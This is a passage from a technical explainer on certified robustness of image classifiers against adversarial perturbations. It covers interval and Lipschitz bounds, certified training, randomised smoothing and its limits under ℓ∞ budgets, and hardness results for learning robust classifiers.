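The lowest margin is negative, so the proof fails, even though the exact search found that the label is safe. The bound combines h_1 = 0.6, which requires x_1 = 0.4, with h_2 = 0.3, which requires x_1 = 0.6, and no image satisfies both. In a deeper network, such impossible combinations accumulate from layer to layer.

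More careful approximations also give weak bounds on networks that weren't trained for them. On small, ordinary MNIST networks, the best approximate method that Tjeng and colleagues compared certified less than half of the true ℓ∞ distance. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that common approximate verifiers fail to certify PGD-trained networks on some images where exact verifiers succeed. It adds that a network trained for one approximation can look less robust under another, so low certified accuracy may reflect a mismatch between training and verifier.

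Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including a certified bound in the training loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound. Training on the upper bound alone greatly reduces natural accuracy, so the leading methods combine the two. Melis and colleagues train a network on a weighted sum of two terms. The first compares the network's probabilities on an attacked image with those that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the original image. The second is the cross-entropy computed from the worst logit gaps that interval arithmetic allows. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points compared with matching the teacher's internal features.

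The combined loss is not a bound, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a verifier checks the trained network. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds tends to work less well than training with interval bounds. One proposed reason is that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

### Lipschitz bounds

Suppose an ℓ2 perturbation δ can move the list of logits by at most L‖δ‖₂. The gap between the correct logit and another one is the inner product of this list with a vector that contains a 1, a −1 and zeros. That vector has length √2, so the gap can shrink by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂, and the label can't change within a radius of

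margin / (√2·L).

With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.71. Under an ℓ∞ budget, if L limits how far any single logit can move, the correct logit can fall by Lε while another rises by Lε, so the radius is margin/(2L). Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't increase the radius, because it scales the margin and L by the same factor.

A good value for L is hard to find. ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the largest stretching factors of all the layers is a valid bound, but it can be extremely loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a stretching factor of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, even though the second layer undoes the first. For ten such pairs, the bound is about a million, while the true constant is still 1.

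Designers therefore build networks whose layers have small Lipschitz constants from the start. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods have achieved clearly higher certified accuracy than other methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a certificate without analysing the network's weights. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify many noisy copies with an ordinary network, and return the most common label. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the underlying network.

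If the most common class has probability p, the smoothed label can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σΦ^(−1)(p),

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The proof looks for the network that is easiest to attack among all those that give this class probability p at x. As in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the worst case is a half-space. Moving x straight towards the boundary of the half-space lowers the probability to Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which reaches one half at distance R.

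If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × Φ^(−1)(0.99) ≈ 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. After a perturbation of length 1, the class still has a probability of at least about 63%. The radius is the best possible without further information about the network, because for any perturbation longer than this radius, some network with the same probabilities would change its label.

The guarantee is much weaker in the ℓ∞ norm. A change of ε to each of 3,072 colour values has an ℓ2 length of 55.4ε, so a radius of 1.16 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.021, which is less than the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. To cover 8/255 with the same noise, p would have to be at least 99.975%.

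Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of the image. The chance of certifying too large a radius for that image is at most 0.1%. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the bound on p is only 99.993%, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

On ImageNet, they certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 19% at a radius of 2. Their table lists σ = 0.5 for the 19% figure. This must be an error, because 100,000 samples can't certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level. The figure probably belongs to σ = 1.

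### Why other noise doesn't solve the ℓ∞ problem

A different noise distribution would not help much against ℓ∞ attacks on a network that uses only the sum of all the pixel values. As in the earlier comparison of random noise with a sign step, independent noise of any shape changes the sum by only about σ√d, while an attacker who changes every pixel by ε changes it by εd. The attacker therefore needs an ε of only about σ/√d to change the sum as much as the noise does.

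Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, turn this argument into a theorem. Suppose the noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, continuous and symmetric, and the two most likely classes have probabilities p_1 ≥ 1/2 and p_2. The largest ℓ∞ radius that holds for every network with these probabilities is at most

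(σ / (2√(2d))) · (1/√(1 − p_1) + 1/√p_2).

With σ = 0.5, p_1 = 0.99 and p_2 = 0.01, the limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.064. This is three times what Gaussian noise certifies and above 8/255, so the theorem doesn't rule out a better distribution at this size. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the limit is 0.009, which is below the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Some alternatives are much worse than Gaussian noise, such as uniform noise of the same variance, which certifies less than 0.0006 on CIFAR-10 however high p_1 is.

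Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They prove that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ radius ε for every network must have a standard deviation of order ε√d in 99% of the pixels. They conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the image as d grows.

This conclusion is too pessimistic if the extra pixels are largely redundant. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images tolerate more noise. If an image grows from 56 to 224 pixels per side, averaging each 4 × 4 block reduces independent noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large. Since √d also grows by a factor of four, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The limits also apply only to certificates based on class probabilities alone, not to interval and Lipschitz bounds, which use the network's weights.

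### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

The residual network in the table of PGD results shows what certified training could achieve at 8/255 in 2018. Its certified accuracy of 22.40% was only a point below its accuracy under PGD, but it classified 27.07% of natural images correctly. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the public leaderboard has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, but this accuracy has not been proved. Melis and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are generally hard to verify, so the networks that look most robust have the largest gap between their accuracy under attack and the accuracy that can be proved.

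Certified training has improved since 2018, but recent work often uses smaller perturbation budgets. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* compares methods at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 1/255 on reduced versions of ImageNet, so its certified accuracies can't be compared directly with leaderboard scores at 8/255 and 4/255.

Certified accuracy is still low for large ℓ2 perturbations. At a radius of 2, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and 24.8% on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, and 8.5% and 5.4% with σ = 0.25. When σ = 0.25, a radius of 2 is eight standard deviations, far more than sampling can certify, so the certificate must use something besides sample counts.

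The same paper plots certified ℓ2 accuracy against accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and attributes part of the gap to conservative certificates. Because the two curves use different norms and budgets, the gap doesn't measure how loose the certificates are.

### Robust classifiers that are infeasible to find

Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known methods produce vulnerable classifiers:

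- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one requires too much data.
- The data are sufficient, but the computation is infeasible.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Their first theorem is evidence that a shortage of data is not what makes robust classifiers hard to learn. If a finite family of classifiers contains a robust one, the number of examples needed to find it grows only logarithmically with the family's size. Suppose there are 2^1000 candidates and one of them is perfectly robust. A candidate that fails under attack on more than 10% of inputs has a probability below 0.9^n of classifying n random examples correctly under attack. About 6,600 examples are enough to eliminate every such candidate with high probability. But this method has to test all 2^1000 candidates, and each test requires finding the worst perturbation of every example, which is also hard to compute.

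Their main theorem describes a task in which no algorithm from a broad class can efficiently learn a robust classifier. The inputs look like Gaussian noise in d dimensions, except within a hidden, randomly chosen subspace. There, the two classes follow well-separated distributions whose low-order statistics match those of the Gaussian. Anyone who knows the subspace can classify robustly, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. A simple linear classifier learns to label natural examples correctly, but it isn't robust.

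The theorem covers algorithms that learn by querying averages over the data, such as the average gradient of a loss. This includes idealised versions of most standard training methods. Such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier that resists small perturbations, even if every answer is exponentially precise.

Nearest-neighbour methods don't work this way, so the theorem doesn't cover them. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents another task that is hard for every efficient algorithm, including these, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The task's robust classifier tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the inputs.

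Both tasks are artificial, and neither paper shows that the robust features of photographs are hidden in this way. People recognise objects fairly robustly, which suggests that a good classifier for photographs exists and is feasible to run, but it doesn't show that training can find one efficiently.
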